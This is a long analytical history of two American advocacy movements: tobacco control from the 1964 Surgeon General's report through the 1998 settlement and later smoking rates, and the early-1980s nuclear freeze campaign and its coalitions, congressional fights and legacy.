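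*Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how Terry's committee was chosen. Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber sat on the committee and Donald Shopland worked for it, so this is an insiders' history, written with pride. In July 1962 Terry called together the health organizations, the American Medical Association, several federal agencies and the tobacco industry. They agreed to exclude anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and drew up a list of 155 scientists and physicians. Each organization could strike off any name for any reason. Five names were struck off, none at the industry's request, according to Peter Hamill, the physician who ran the selection. Hamill picked ten people for their competence and open minds. He made sure to include at least one nominated by the industry's research body, and ended up with two.

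The rule against prior opinions forced out the study's executive director, Herman Kraybill, a government scientist. After Terry announced his appointment, Kraybill told a reporter from his home town that the evidence "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard", and he had to step down before the committee first met. Nobody filled his post, so Hamill did both jobs until he had to take medical leave for exhaustion and three ruptured discs.

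David Rutstein, a professor of preventive medicine at Harvard, protested that almost everyone who knew the subject had already taken a stand, so Terry was holding "a popularity contest". His complaint was reasonable, because the rule against people who had taken a stand kept out Wynder and every other scientist who had done the main studies. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) points out that the committee had only one epidemiologist and one statistician, although the case rested mainly on epidemiology. Members of the public worried that the committee would favor the industry. A couple in Minnesota asked how a committee picked partly from the tobacco companies' nominees could be unbiased.

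These suspicions helped Terry once the committee published its findings. It released its report on Saturday, January 11, 1964, so that the stock exchange would be closed. The report concluded that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men and was a hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action". The committee's members had read some 7,000 articles with the help of about 150 consultants, and had agreed to publish only what they all accepted. At least two of them smoked cigarettes. The companies had approved the list from which the members were chosen, so they could hardly accuse them of bias, and most of the industry stayed quiet for several weeks.

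The method worked because the evidence was so strong. Across the seven cohort studies the committee reviewed, smokers died of lung cancer at about 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers. With weaker evidence, a panel of newcomers who needed unanimity would probably have agreed on very little. Even with this evidence, the unanimity rule made the committee cautious, and many members thought the first version of the conclusions was too timid. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* notes that the committee's report described smoking as a habit, not an addiction.

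Parascandola and colleagues also found that the committee reasoned less systematically than its reputation suggests. It had listed five criteria for deciding whether one thing causes another: consistency, strength, specificity, timing and coherence with other knowledge. In practice it relied mostly on the strength of the association and its coherence, and for some cancers it didn't mention specificity or timing at all.

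The effect was larger on opinion than on behavior. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. Consumption fell by 15 percent in the first three months, but by only 5 percent over the whole year. Total sales set records in 1965 and 1966, according to American Heritage, though sales per adult never again reached their 1963 level of 4,345 cigarettes a year.

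The companies soon found a response that didn't require disputing the science. In an internal memo eighteen days after the report, the president of Philip Morris's tobacco business proposed giving smokers a "psychological crutch" and defending their right to choose. He also wanted Congress to pass a mild labeling law before the states could pass harsher ones. Congress passed such a law in 1965, replacing a stricter rule that the Federal Trade Commission had drafted. If smoking harmed only smokers, and the pack carried a warning, the industry could say the matter was closed.

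### The American Medical Association's delay

Doctors gave the new campaign its authority, but their main professional body, the American Medical Association (AMA), was slow to join. When Burney made his statement in 1959, the editor of the AMA's journal, JAMA, published a rebuttal, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society recounts in *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*. In December 1963, a few weeks before Terry's committee reported, the AMA ordered its own long-range study, saying that the evidence had many gaps. The Center's *AMA Will Undertake Smoking-Health Study* adds that the industry had offered the AMA an initial $5 million that fall, and that neither side made the offer public until after Terry's report came out. Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon, who objected to the study without knowing about the offer, said that the plan could not have served the industry better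 if someone had designed it to.

In February 1964 the executive vice president of the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission to oppose warning labels, arguing that the hazards were already "common knowledge". By then the tobacco industry had granted the AMA $10 million for research, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which cites the historian Richard Kluger. An AMA trustee told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that six companies had given $15 million over ten years, while the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All* gives a figure of $18 million. Of the 795 grants made with the money, 247 went to members of the AMA's own research committee or to their institutions. The AMA published the results in 1978, and they confirmed the findings of Surgeon General Luther Terry's committee.

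The Center is a severe critic of the AMA, whose own account differs. According to the AMA's timeline in *Telescoping 50 years*, it acknowledged the harms of smoking in 1964 and declared a "war on smoking" in 1972. Both accounts may be accurate, because an organization can issue a statement and still take money to keep a question open. The AMA also had a political motive, because it was fighting the proposal that became Medicare, public health insurance for the elderly, and needed the votes of congressmen from tobacco states.

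In a 1965 national survey cited by LeMaistre and colleagues, more than 90 percent of physicians associated smoking with lung cancer. The movement got its medical authority from individual doctors, researchers and the charities that had written to Kennedy. It did without the AMA for well over a decade, years it would have lost if it had waited for the profession's official leadership.

### Nonsmokers as victims

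In July 1962 a woman in Durham, North Carolina, wrote to Terry asking him to consider people who "have to endure" other people's smoke. His committee looked into it but decided there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Gaston's generation had made the same complaint, but the medical campaign had so far focused on smokers.

That changed in 1971. In January the new surgeon general, Jesse Steinfeld, called for a bill of rights for nonsmokers. The same month Clara Gouin, a housewife in Maryland, started the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, or GASP, in her living room. She sent out buttons and newsletters, and people in other towns formed their own chapters. Sarah Milov, who tells this story in *The Cigarette* (2019), shows how much these activists took from environmentalism and from the civil rights and consumer movements. The group's name classed tobacco smoke as pollution, the subject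 the Royal College had set aside.

These recruits wanted clean air at work and in restaurants, rather than to save smokers from themselves. Many disliked the smell or had asthma. In terms of Snow's theory of recruitment, the campaign had extended its frame to people with a grievance of their own. Most American adults didn't smoke even in the 1960s, so the campaign now had a potential majority. The industry understood this early. In a 1978 report to the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, a pollster warned that concern about nonsmokers was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced.

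The activists had campaigned without a medical case until January 1981, when the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study that followed 91,540 nonsmoking wives for 14 years. Each year, lung cancer killed about 8.7 in 100,000 of those whose husbands didn't smoke, compared with about 18.1 in 100,000 of those whose husbands smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day. The Tobacco Institute bought advertisements claiming that Hirayama had made a statistical error, although scientists working for the industry privately thought he was right.

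The movement's most effective political argument, that secondhand smoke harms bystanders, rested on weaker evidence than its original one. Hirayama had found a doubling of a small risk, far from the tenfold difference of 1964, and later studies have mostly put the increase in lung cancer from a spouse's smoke at 20 to 30 percent. Parascandola and colleagues note that the 1964 and 1982 reports never called smoking the cause of a cancer when the pooled case-control studies gave an odds ratio below 3. The evidence about wives would not have met that informal standard. There were good reasons to depart from it, since smokers and bystanders inhale many of the same carcinogens, and Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

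The new argument won laws that the original one had not. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975. In California, where voters rejected statewide measures in 1978 and 1980 after heavy spending by the industry, activists turned to the cities. San Francisco passed a workplace ordinance in 1983, and the tobacco companies forced a referendum on it and narrowly lost. Local politics suited activists with little money because the industry's lobbyists, who knew every state capitol, could not be at every city council meeting, and council members had to face their neighbors. The companies responded mainly by asking state legislatures for weak laws that barred cities from passing strong ones.

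The newcomers had asked for clean air, but their campaign also served the goal of getting people to stop smoking, by making it easier to quit. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies in 2002 and found that in workplaces that went entirely smoke-free, the share of employees who smoked fell by 3.8 percentage points, and those who went on smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day. But others now sent smokers outdoors and often looked down on them, which revived some of Gaston's disapproval, this time with better science behind it.

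### Children and the "pediatric disease"

The next change came in March 1995, when David Kessler, a pediatrician who headed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called nicotine addiction a "pediatric disease" in a speech. Most adult smokers had started before they were 18, so the industry depended on recruiting minors every year, and its argument about adults' free choice did not apply to minors. In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as nicotine-delivery devices, but used it mainly to restrict sales and advertising to the young. That year several health organizations and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy, set up the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to press for such measures.

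There were many more parents than people who hated smoke in restaurants, and politicians of both parties could side with children at little risk. The messengers had also changed again, and were now a pediatrician and an organization with "kids" in its name.

Some of the movement's most experienced people thought this focus on young people was a mistake. Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, called it a "youth access trap" in a 1996 editorial. He argued that rules against selling to minors do little, because teenagers get cigarettes from friends and from shops that break the rules. He also argued that telling a 15-year-old that smoking is for adults is close to advertising it. Tobacco companies sponsored programs telling children not to smoke, and supported youth laws that also blocked stronger local ordinances. Helping a 50-year-old quit can save a life soon,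 while a child who never starts smoking gains most of the benefit decades later.

Evidence supports much of this. Fichtenberg and Glantz found no detectable relation between how well shops obeyed the age limit and how many teenagers smoked. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues reported in 2002 that teenagers who had seen Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke." campaign were, if anything, more open to smoking. The League's board had similarly retreated to teaching children in 1921, and the laws about minors that survived the 1920s did not stop smoking from becoming a national habit.

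Advocates could talk about children without settling for age limits. They also used the argument to push for higher taxes, which deter teenagers most but lead adults to quit as well, and for FDA authority over the whole product. The best evidence for their side is the decline in youth smoking. In 1997, 36.4 percent of high school students had smoked in the past month, and in 2024, according to a different federal survey, 1.7 percent had. Taxes, smoke-free laws, hard-hitting advertisements and, late in the period, vaping all contributed, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the appeal to parents worked. But it is hard to reconcile with the fear that concentrating on children would leave the industry with a steady supply of new smokers. Glantz's objection holds against age limits and industry programs but is weaker against the appeal to parents.

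### The settlement of 1997

By then the movement included trial lawyers and state governments. Starting with Mississippi in 1994, attorneys general had sued tobacco companies to recover what their states had spent treating sick smokers. In the spring of 1997 the companies began to negotiate, and Matthew Myers, a lawyer and one of the leaders of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined the talks. Most of his allies learned of it when the news leaked in April.

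Under the agreement announced on June 20, the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept some FDA regulation and limits on advertising, and pay penalties if youth smoking didn't fall fast enough. In return, they wanted Congress to bar class actions against them, bar punitive damages for past conduct, and cap the damages they paid each year.

The coalition split over the limit on liability. The Campaign, the American Cancer Society and by then the AMA were willing to work from the deal and improve it in Congress. Glantz, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and the American Lung Association opposed any limit on liability, and Koop and Kessler lent their authority to a tougher plan. Some of the dispute was about tactics. The opponents thought the companies were weaker than ever and that lawsuits were the only way to get their internal documents. They also objected that nobody had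 chosen Myers to bargain for them. The more basic disagreement was over whether the movement wanted to make the tobacco industry behave better or destroy it, a question everyone had been able to put off by talking about children.

A bill sponsored by Senator John McCain of Arizona grew out of the deal and became harsher on the companies over time. It would have raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by $1.10. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and spent about $40 million on advertising against it. In May the Senate removed what was left of the cap on damages, and in June the bill died, three votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed. That November the companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion. This smaller agreement limited marketing but gave the FDA no authority, and most states spent most of the money on things other than tobacco control.

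Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who knew both camps well, tells the story in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). He criticizes Myers for going into the talks without consulting enough people, but mainly argues that the movement threw away a historic opportunity. He says some opponents treated compromise itself as betrayal and attacked Myers personally when they should have been helping to get the best bill available. His critics answer that the companies, not the activists, killed the bill, and that the companies would have gained permanent immunity in exchange for promises that Congress could weaken.

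The critics were right about immunity. In 2006 a federal judge found the major companies guilty of a decades-long fraud, in a case that drew heavily on their internal documents, and in 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco without protecting the companies from lawsuits. But Pertschuk was right that refusing the deal did harm. The 2009 law came eleven years after the McCain bill failed, and the Campaign got it by bargaining again, this time with Philip Morris. A price rise of $1.10 in 1998 would have led many smokers to quit in the meantime. The two sides could not settle their dispute because the coalition had no procedure for deciding who could negotiate or what they could concede.

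### How much of the decline belongs to the movement

These are the shares of American adults who smoked, from the federal government's National Health Interview Survey. The first and the last two figures appear in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Adults who smoked | Stage of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | The year after Terry's report |
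| 1980 | 33.2% | The year before Hirayama's study |
| 1990 | 25.5% | After a decade of local smoke-free laws |
| 1997 | 24.7% | Settlement talks |
| 2009 | 20.6% | FDA authority |
| 2024 | 9.9% | First year below 10% |
| 2025 | 9.1% | Latest figure |

More than a quarter of the decline in adult smoking came before 1980, when the message was still mainly medical and few places had strong smoke-free laws. The rate fell faster in the 1980s, as those laws spread. The measured rate hardly moved between 1990 and 1997, partly because in 1992 the survey began counting people who smoke only on some days. Youth prevention could lower the adult rate only slowly, as nonsmoking teenagers grew up and older smokers died.

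A study in JAMA for the fiftieth anniversary of Terry's report estimated that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths by 2012, and the American Medical Association's *50 years of anti-smoking efforts save 8 million lives* repeats that figure. The economist Kenneth Warner, in his foreword to *Clearing the Air*, now puts the number at 10 million or more, compared with the 20 to 25 million Americans smoking has killed since 1964. Estimates like these depend on a guess about what would have happened without tobacco control. The JAMA study assumed that smoking patterns from before 1964 would have continued, and attributed the whole difference to tobacco control.

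The movement very likely deserves credit for most of the fall in smoking up to about 2010 and a smaller share of the change since, but nobody has measured the split precisely. Some people would have quit without any campaign, simply because newspapers were reporting the research. Consumption had already dipped by 6 percent in 1954, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, though it soon recovered. The companies also raised prices for their own reasons, and since about 2010 many smokers have switched to e-cigarettes. But it took taxes, smoke-free laws and limits on advertising to produce a lasting decline, and people had to fight a rich opponent to get them.

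Many people also still use nicotine, even though fewer smoke cigarettes. Fortune (2026) reports that about 7 percent of adults used e-cigarettes in 2025, and Agaku (2026) found that 18.8 percent, or 47.7 million people, used at least one tobacco product in 2024. The Partnership to End Addiction explains that outside researchers had to publish the 2024 smoking rate because federal cuts had gutted the government office that used to do it.

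## The nuclear freeze campaign's single demand, church networks and party allies

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Pacifists and veteran peace activists started it, and during the Cold War opponents could accuse them of helping the enemy, a more dangerous charge than moralizing. Within three years, about 70 percent of Americans, most of the large Protestant churches and a majority of the House of Representatives supported a freeze in some form. The campaign grew much faster than tobacco control, which had needed decades to find new messengers and arguments, by offering one short demand that existing organizations could take up.

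### Pacifism and the charge of Soviet influence

Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, wrote the campaign's founding proposal. Her institute published it in April 1980 with the Quaker American Friends Service Committee, the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, and Clergy and Laity Concerned, which had formed to oppose the Vietnam War. Randall Kehler, who organized the first ballot campaign, had been sentenced to 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft. Pacifists had therefore helped found the campaign. The campaign also faced an old suspicion of Soviet sympathies, which SANE, an earlier antinuclear group, had tried to escape in 1960 by expelling suspected communists.

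President Ronald Reagan revived the charge of manipulation on October 4, 1982, when he said that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest and sincere people. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) replayed the remarks. At a press conference in November, he added that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate some of the big demonstrations. When reporters asked for evidence, the White House produced a list of published articles. An Associated Press story, printed as The Michigan Daily's *Reader's Digest source of Reagan claim* (1982), found that the articles contained few references to the American campaign and mostly concerned Western Europe. One main source was a Reader's Digest article by Barron, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, which described a worldwide Soviet operation, named "nuclear freeze", against new American weapons.

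Forsberg answered the article point by point in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. The article had noted that the campaign held its founding conference a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech, but she had published her proposal almost a year before that speech. Two Soviet citizens did attend the conference, at the organizers' invitation, to explain how Moscow might respond. They were unenthusiastic about a freeze and urged the Americans to ratify the SALT II arms treaty instead.

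Official investigators found that the Soviets had tried to influence the peace movement, but found no evidence that they controlled the freeze campaign. Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, announced in December 1982 that its hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. The Wall Street Journal replied in an editorial that hardly anyone had claimed they did. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983) includes that editorial and a National Security Council talking point that quotes the FBI's Edward O'Malley. He had testified that KGB officers had asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings and help plan demonstrations.

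The most detailed account is a declassified FBI report, which a Florida congressman put into the Congressional Record (1983) that March. It focuses on the committee that organized a huge rally in New York on June 12, 1982. The US Peace Council, an affiliate of a Soviet front organization, had at least one seat on the executive committee, and its representatives wanted the rally to criticize only American weapons. After a quarrel, the committee settled on a call that addressed all nuclear powers but put its "primary focus" on the US government. The FBI still concluded that the Soviets did not dominate the freeze movement and were not primarily responsible for the large turnout.

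Reagan was thus partly right about the rally's committee, but neither the FBI nor the White House showed that foreign agents had created the freeze campaign or chosen its demand. The quarrel over the rally also shows why the demand's wording mattered. Communists on the committee wanted to single out the United States, while Forsberg's proposal required the same of both the United States and the Soviet Union.

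### What Forsberg proposed

In 1979 the main peace groups were already promoting a moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons that would bind only the United States. Forsberg had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and was studying for a doctorate in arms control. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she at first suggested that the groups unite behind two goals, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second goal, and she told a meeting of activists that most Americans would completely agree with them if they made their moratorium bilateral.

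Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles, and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. It would not cut existing arsenals, but Forsberg presented it as a first step toward reductions. She argued that because the two sides were roughly equal, both could stop without either falling behind.

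Forsberg had designed the proposal to recruit people. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that it had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". Earlier arms treaties set separate ceilings for several kinds of launcher, and few people outside government could follow the arguments over them, but anyone could understand a demand to stop. A voter who distrusted Moscow could support the proposal because it would bind the Soviets too, and a pacifist could support it as the start of disarmament.

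She and another activist, George Sommaripa, also wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace groups, then the major interest groups, then "Middle America" through public education, and only then enter electoral politics. Earth Day's organizers, by contrast, had invited everyone at once and let them choose their own subjects.

Many arms control specialists disliked the proposal, including some who wanted fewer weapons. One difficulty was verification. Satellites can count missile silos, and instruments can detect most missile and warhead tests, but neither can show what a factory is making. Supporters replied that a complete ban is easier to police than a numerical limit, because a single new missile of a banned type would prove a violation. But a production ban would still have needed inspections of a kind the Soviet government had always refused.

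A freeze would also have stopped improvements that made war less likely. A country whose land-based missiles are vulnerable to a surprise attack has a reason to fire them in a crisis before it loses them, so replacing them with missiles that can survive an attack makes both sides safer. Forsberg's rule would have barred such replacements. But it would also have barred the MX, the American missile that worried many of the same specialists most. The MX carried ten warheads accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which gave Soviet commanders a reason to fire first.

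The third difficulty was Europe, where the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles. NATO had not yet deployed the missiles it planned in response, so an immediate freeze would have kept that imbalance. Reagan made a broader version of this argument at a press conference on March 31, 1982, saying that a freeze would leave the Soviets no incentive to negotiate cuts. He also claimed they had "a definite margin of superiority". The Texas Observer (1982) doubted that he could justify this if he meant strategic nuclear weapons. The objection about Europe was stronger because it didn't depend on who was ahead overall.

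### Town meetings, doctors and churches

Kehler tested the proposal in November 1980 by putting it on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan the same day, according to the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. In March 1982 about 160 town meetings in Vermont endorsed it. By that October, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, more than 400 cities, towns and counties had endorsed it. Town meetings had no power over missiles, but they let people support the freeze as town residents, without joining a peace group.

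Much of this growth came from a fear of nuclear war that the campaign had not created. Reagan had begun a large military buildup, and members of his administration talked about fighting a limited nuclear war. In a September 1981 Gallup poll cited in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*, 70 percent of respondents said nuclear war was a real possibility. The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that such policy changes explain the rise of antinuclear movements better than activists' tactics do. When experts who favor restraint lose the argument inside government, they turn to the public for help.

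Roger Molander had worked on nuclear policy at the National Security Council under three presidents before founding Ground Zero, which taught people about the effects of nuclear war and took no position on the freeze. In April 1982 it held a week of talks, vigils and films in 650 communities. By then the pediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors described what one bomb would do to a particular city and how few of its hospitals would survive to treat the burned. As with smoking, doctors could present the danger as a medical matter, on which they had an authority that peace activists lacked.

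The churches did even more to protect the campaign from the charge of disloyalty. They had congregations in every state, and many of their members had never joined a protest. The National Council of Churches and most of the large mainline Protestant denominations endorsed the freeze. In California, Jo and Nick Seidita started with their fellow Unitarian Universalists when they began the drive for a statewide vote. In an April 1982 memo that Maar found, Reagan aide Red Cavaney warned that clergy would give the campaign the moral weight it needed, and suggested it might be best "not to deride" people whose belief in a freeze had moral roots. According to the FBI, the KGB also wanted American clergy in the peace movement because their presence made it look legitimate.

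Evangelical leaders were divided. The preacher Billy Graham spoke against the arms race, while Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, bought newspaper advertisements attacking "freezeniks". Ordinary evangelicals favored a freeze by more than three to one, according to a Gallup poll that Maar cites. On March 8, 1983, Reagan argued against the freeze in a speech to the National Association of Evangelicals, where he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

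### The Catholic bishops' own position

The Roman Catholic bishops were the campaign's most valuable allies and the ones supporters and opponents most often misdescribed. Many bishops endorsed the freeze as individuals. As a body, they spent more than two years writing a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, which they adopted on May 3, 1983, by 238 votes to 9.

In it the bishops supported "immediate, bilateral, verifiable agreements" to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. This is very close to Forsberg's wording. The third draft had replaced "halt" with the weaker "curb" before the bishops voted to restore "halt". But they added in a note that they had chosen their own language because they didn't want to be identified with one political initiative.

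The bishops' own position came from Catholic teaching on just war and went further than the freeze. They rejected any deliberate attack on civilian populations and could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war. They also doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited. But they stopped short of pacifism. Following Pope John Paul II, they accepted nuclear deterrence on strict conditions, and only as a step toward disarmament. A Catholic could therefore agree with the bishops and still oppose the freeze on practical grounds, or support the freeze and reject their rules on using nuclear weapons.

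The distinction protected the bishops' independence, and the White House used it. Officials stayed polite and claimed to disagree with nothing in the letter. Reagan had won the Catholic vote in 1980 by only 47 to 46 percent, and an anonymous memo circulating in the administration in December 1982 proposed talking about abortion to keep Catholics from following their bishops on the freeze.

### Half a million people or a million

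The rally on June 12 coincided with a United Nations session on disarmament and ended in Central Park. The FBI's 1983 report estimated attendance at nearly a million, though O'Malley had earlier testified that it was about 500,000. By either count, it was the largest political demonstration in American history at the time. More than 100 national organizations sponsored it, so the turnout cannot be credited to the freeze campaign alone.

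On November 2, nine states voted on freeze proposals, which passed in all but Arizona. Wisconsin had already approved one in September. The votes were advisory, but together they reached between a quarter and a third of the national electorate. The closest win was in California, by 52 to 48 percent, after a hard campaign in which the administration worked with local opponents. Supporters there included Catholic bishops, corporate lawyers, Berkeley radicals and both of Reagan's daughters.

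In the California campaign, a major donor gained power as the movement grew. Harold Willens, a businessman who supplied much of the money, feared that a "fringe group" would take over the campaign. He made decisions in Los Angeles and expected activists in the north to follow them. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, including a television spot in which Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon threatened each other with lit matches in a room flooded with gasoline. One activist complained that the money had done nothing to build a network that could produce 100 letters at short notice. The campaign won the vote but left less organization behind than Earth Day's months of local planning had.

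Andrew Kohut, the president of Gallup, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that close to 70 percent of the public favored a mutual, verifiable freeze, and that the idea had been popular since pollsters first asked about it. But 61 percent would oppose a freeze that left the Soviets with an advantage, and 60 percent didn't trust them to keep their side of the bargain. The economy mattered far more to most voters. John Isaacs, whose political committee was trying to defeat opponents of the freeze, thought that only 2 to 5 percent of people would base their vote on the issue. California voters approved the freeze but also elected Pete Wilson, who had opposed it, to the Senate over Governor Jerry Brown, who had supported it.

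### Two kinds of freeze in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on March 10, 1982, about two years earlier than Forsberg's plan had called for. House members introduced companion resolutions. The nonbinding Senate resolution asked the two powers to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze. Activists had wanted more, but two well-known senators could get the proposal onto the evening news.

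Opponents soon backed a rival resolution, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, that called for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. The United States and the Soviet Union would negotiate large cuts before freezing their arsenals, and could keep building weapons in the meantime. Reagan endorsed this version, which suited a strategy proposed by James Cicconi, an aide to the White House chief of staff. In a memo quoted by Maar, Cicconi argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the "freeze language".

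The tactic worked on August 5, 1982, when the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a call for an immediate negotiated freeze with the administration's version. Afterwards, Representative John Rousselot of California objected that Isaacs's group had listed him as an opponent. "We are for a nuclear freeze," he told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, provided the country arrived at it in a constructive way. In the same interview, he said the KGB had manipulated the movement.

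The November elections brought more Democrats into the House. In the spring of 1983, the House debated a new freeze resolution for weeks, and members weakened it through amendments. The most important amendment, by Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, would end the freeze if the two sides didn't agree on reductions within a reasonable, specified period. This addressed the objection that a freeze would remove the incentive for cuts, but it also made Forsberg's proposed halt temporary. The amended resolution passed on May 4 by 278 votes to 149, with 60 Republicans in favor.

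On May 24 the same House voted 239 to 186 to release $625 million for the MX, a missile that the freeze would have banned. Since the House has 435 seats, at least

278 + 239 − 435 = 82

members must have voted for both. Some of them had a defense. A group of moderate Democrats supported the MX in return for Reagan's promise to be more flexible in arms talks and to develop a smaller missile with a single warhead, and a member who saw the MX as something to trade away could consistently want a freeze later. But the freeze resolution had no legal force, and the vote on the MX released money. At the end of October the Senate, which the Republicans controlled, set the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution aside by 58 votes to 40.

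### The 1984 election and the merger with SANE

By then the campaign was losing ground outside Congress too. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. Allies such as the physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him partly as an answer to the freeze. Reagan may not have chosen it for that reason, since he had long disliked relying on retaliation, but the plan let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, which made it harder to win support for agreements with Moscow.

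In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about what ordinary Soviet and American couples might say to each other if they met. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and their nominee, Walter Mondale, endorsed it. But he didn't make arms control the center of his campaign, and he lost 49 states. The freeze was still popular, but many people who favored it preferred Reagan on other grounds, and those who had worried about his intentions had less reason to after his change of tone.

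In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE to form SANE/FREEZE, which worked on a much wider range of issues and renamed itself Peace Action in 1993. Forsberg had won broad support by dropping opposition to military intervention from her original plan. After the merger, the movement took up such issues again, but it was far smaller by then.

### Who gets credit for the treaties

Meyer attributes this decline partly to the campaign's success. He argues that movements gather around demands short enough for a placard, and shrink once government appears able to manage the problem, even if it hasn't solved it. Reagan made mass protest seem less urgent by reopening arms talks and speaking more carefully. Elected allies gave the campaign access and publicity, but they also moved the dispute into committees and elections, where the activists had less control. Maar agrees that the freeze "became the victim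 of its own successes", but puts more weight on politicians who used its popularity and weakened its demand.

Wittner claims much more, writing that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. This is partly true. In 1987 the two powers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range arsenals, and in 1992 Congress halted American nuclear tests under a law that Hatfield cosponsored. But the United States had meanwhile deployed the MX and other new weapons, and it stopped testing only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. David Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, also lists stopping the MX among the campaign's achievements. Congress did limit deployment to 50 missiles in 1985, down from the 200 President Carter had planned, but the missile's cost and Western states' opposition to having it on their land also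 contributed.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), which covers several waves of protest since the 1950s, that protest made American presidents more willing to enter arms talks. It did so by making refusal riskier at elections and by strengthening officials and legislators who already wanted negotiations. The dates fit this quite well. On April 17, 1982, the day before Ground Zero Week, Reagan said in a radio address that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". On May 9 he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons, which opened in June. The talks on missiles in Europe had started in November 1981, too early for the American campaign to have been the main cause. European protesters are more likely to have influenced those.

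But getting a government to negotiate is easier than getting it to agree. Many observers thought Reagan's first proposals were meant to fail, because they demanded much larger sacrifices from the Soviets than from the United States. Paul Lettow and other historians reply that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and had since before the campaign existed. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), gives the decisive role to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in March 1985 and made concessions his predecessors had refused. Meyer thinks the revival of arms control under public pressure gave Gorbachev the leverage to pursue his reforms. This is harder to show, since Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to want the arms race to end.

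The evidence best supports the conclusion that the campaign helped change what Reagan said in 1982 and brought forward the talks on long-range weapons. The treaties depended more on Gorbachev and on a president willing to respond to him. By the time the two leaders signed the first treaty, the freeze campaign no longer existed as a separate organization.

### The price of a mutual demand

The campaign kept to its message better than Earth Day had because almost everyone in it used the same few words, though they meant different things by them. Kehler saw a freeze as a step toward disarmament, while some members of Congress saw it as a reason to hold more talks. A coalition whose members agree on a word or a demand but understand it differently is sometimes called a conflationary alliance. Such an alliance can grow quickly because its members don't have to settle their differences until someone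 has to write the demand into law.

Forsberg could not easily have avoided this. Her most important decision was to make the freeze mutual, which answered the charge of disloyalty and won over people who would never have supported an American moratorium. But a mutual freeze also needed Soviet consent, so no member of Congress could bring one about or be blamed when it didn't happen. A demand to cut off money for the MX would have forced members to choose, but it required nothing of Moscow, and the 60 percent of Americans who didn't trust the Soviets might well have rejected it. In 1984 the campaign's allies in Congress tried to combine the two approaches, with bills to suspend money for testing and deploying new weapons as long as the Soviets also stopped. This would have made supporting a freeze politically risky, but by then the Soviets had walked out of the arms talks and the large protests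 had ended.

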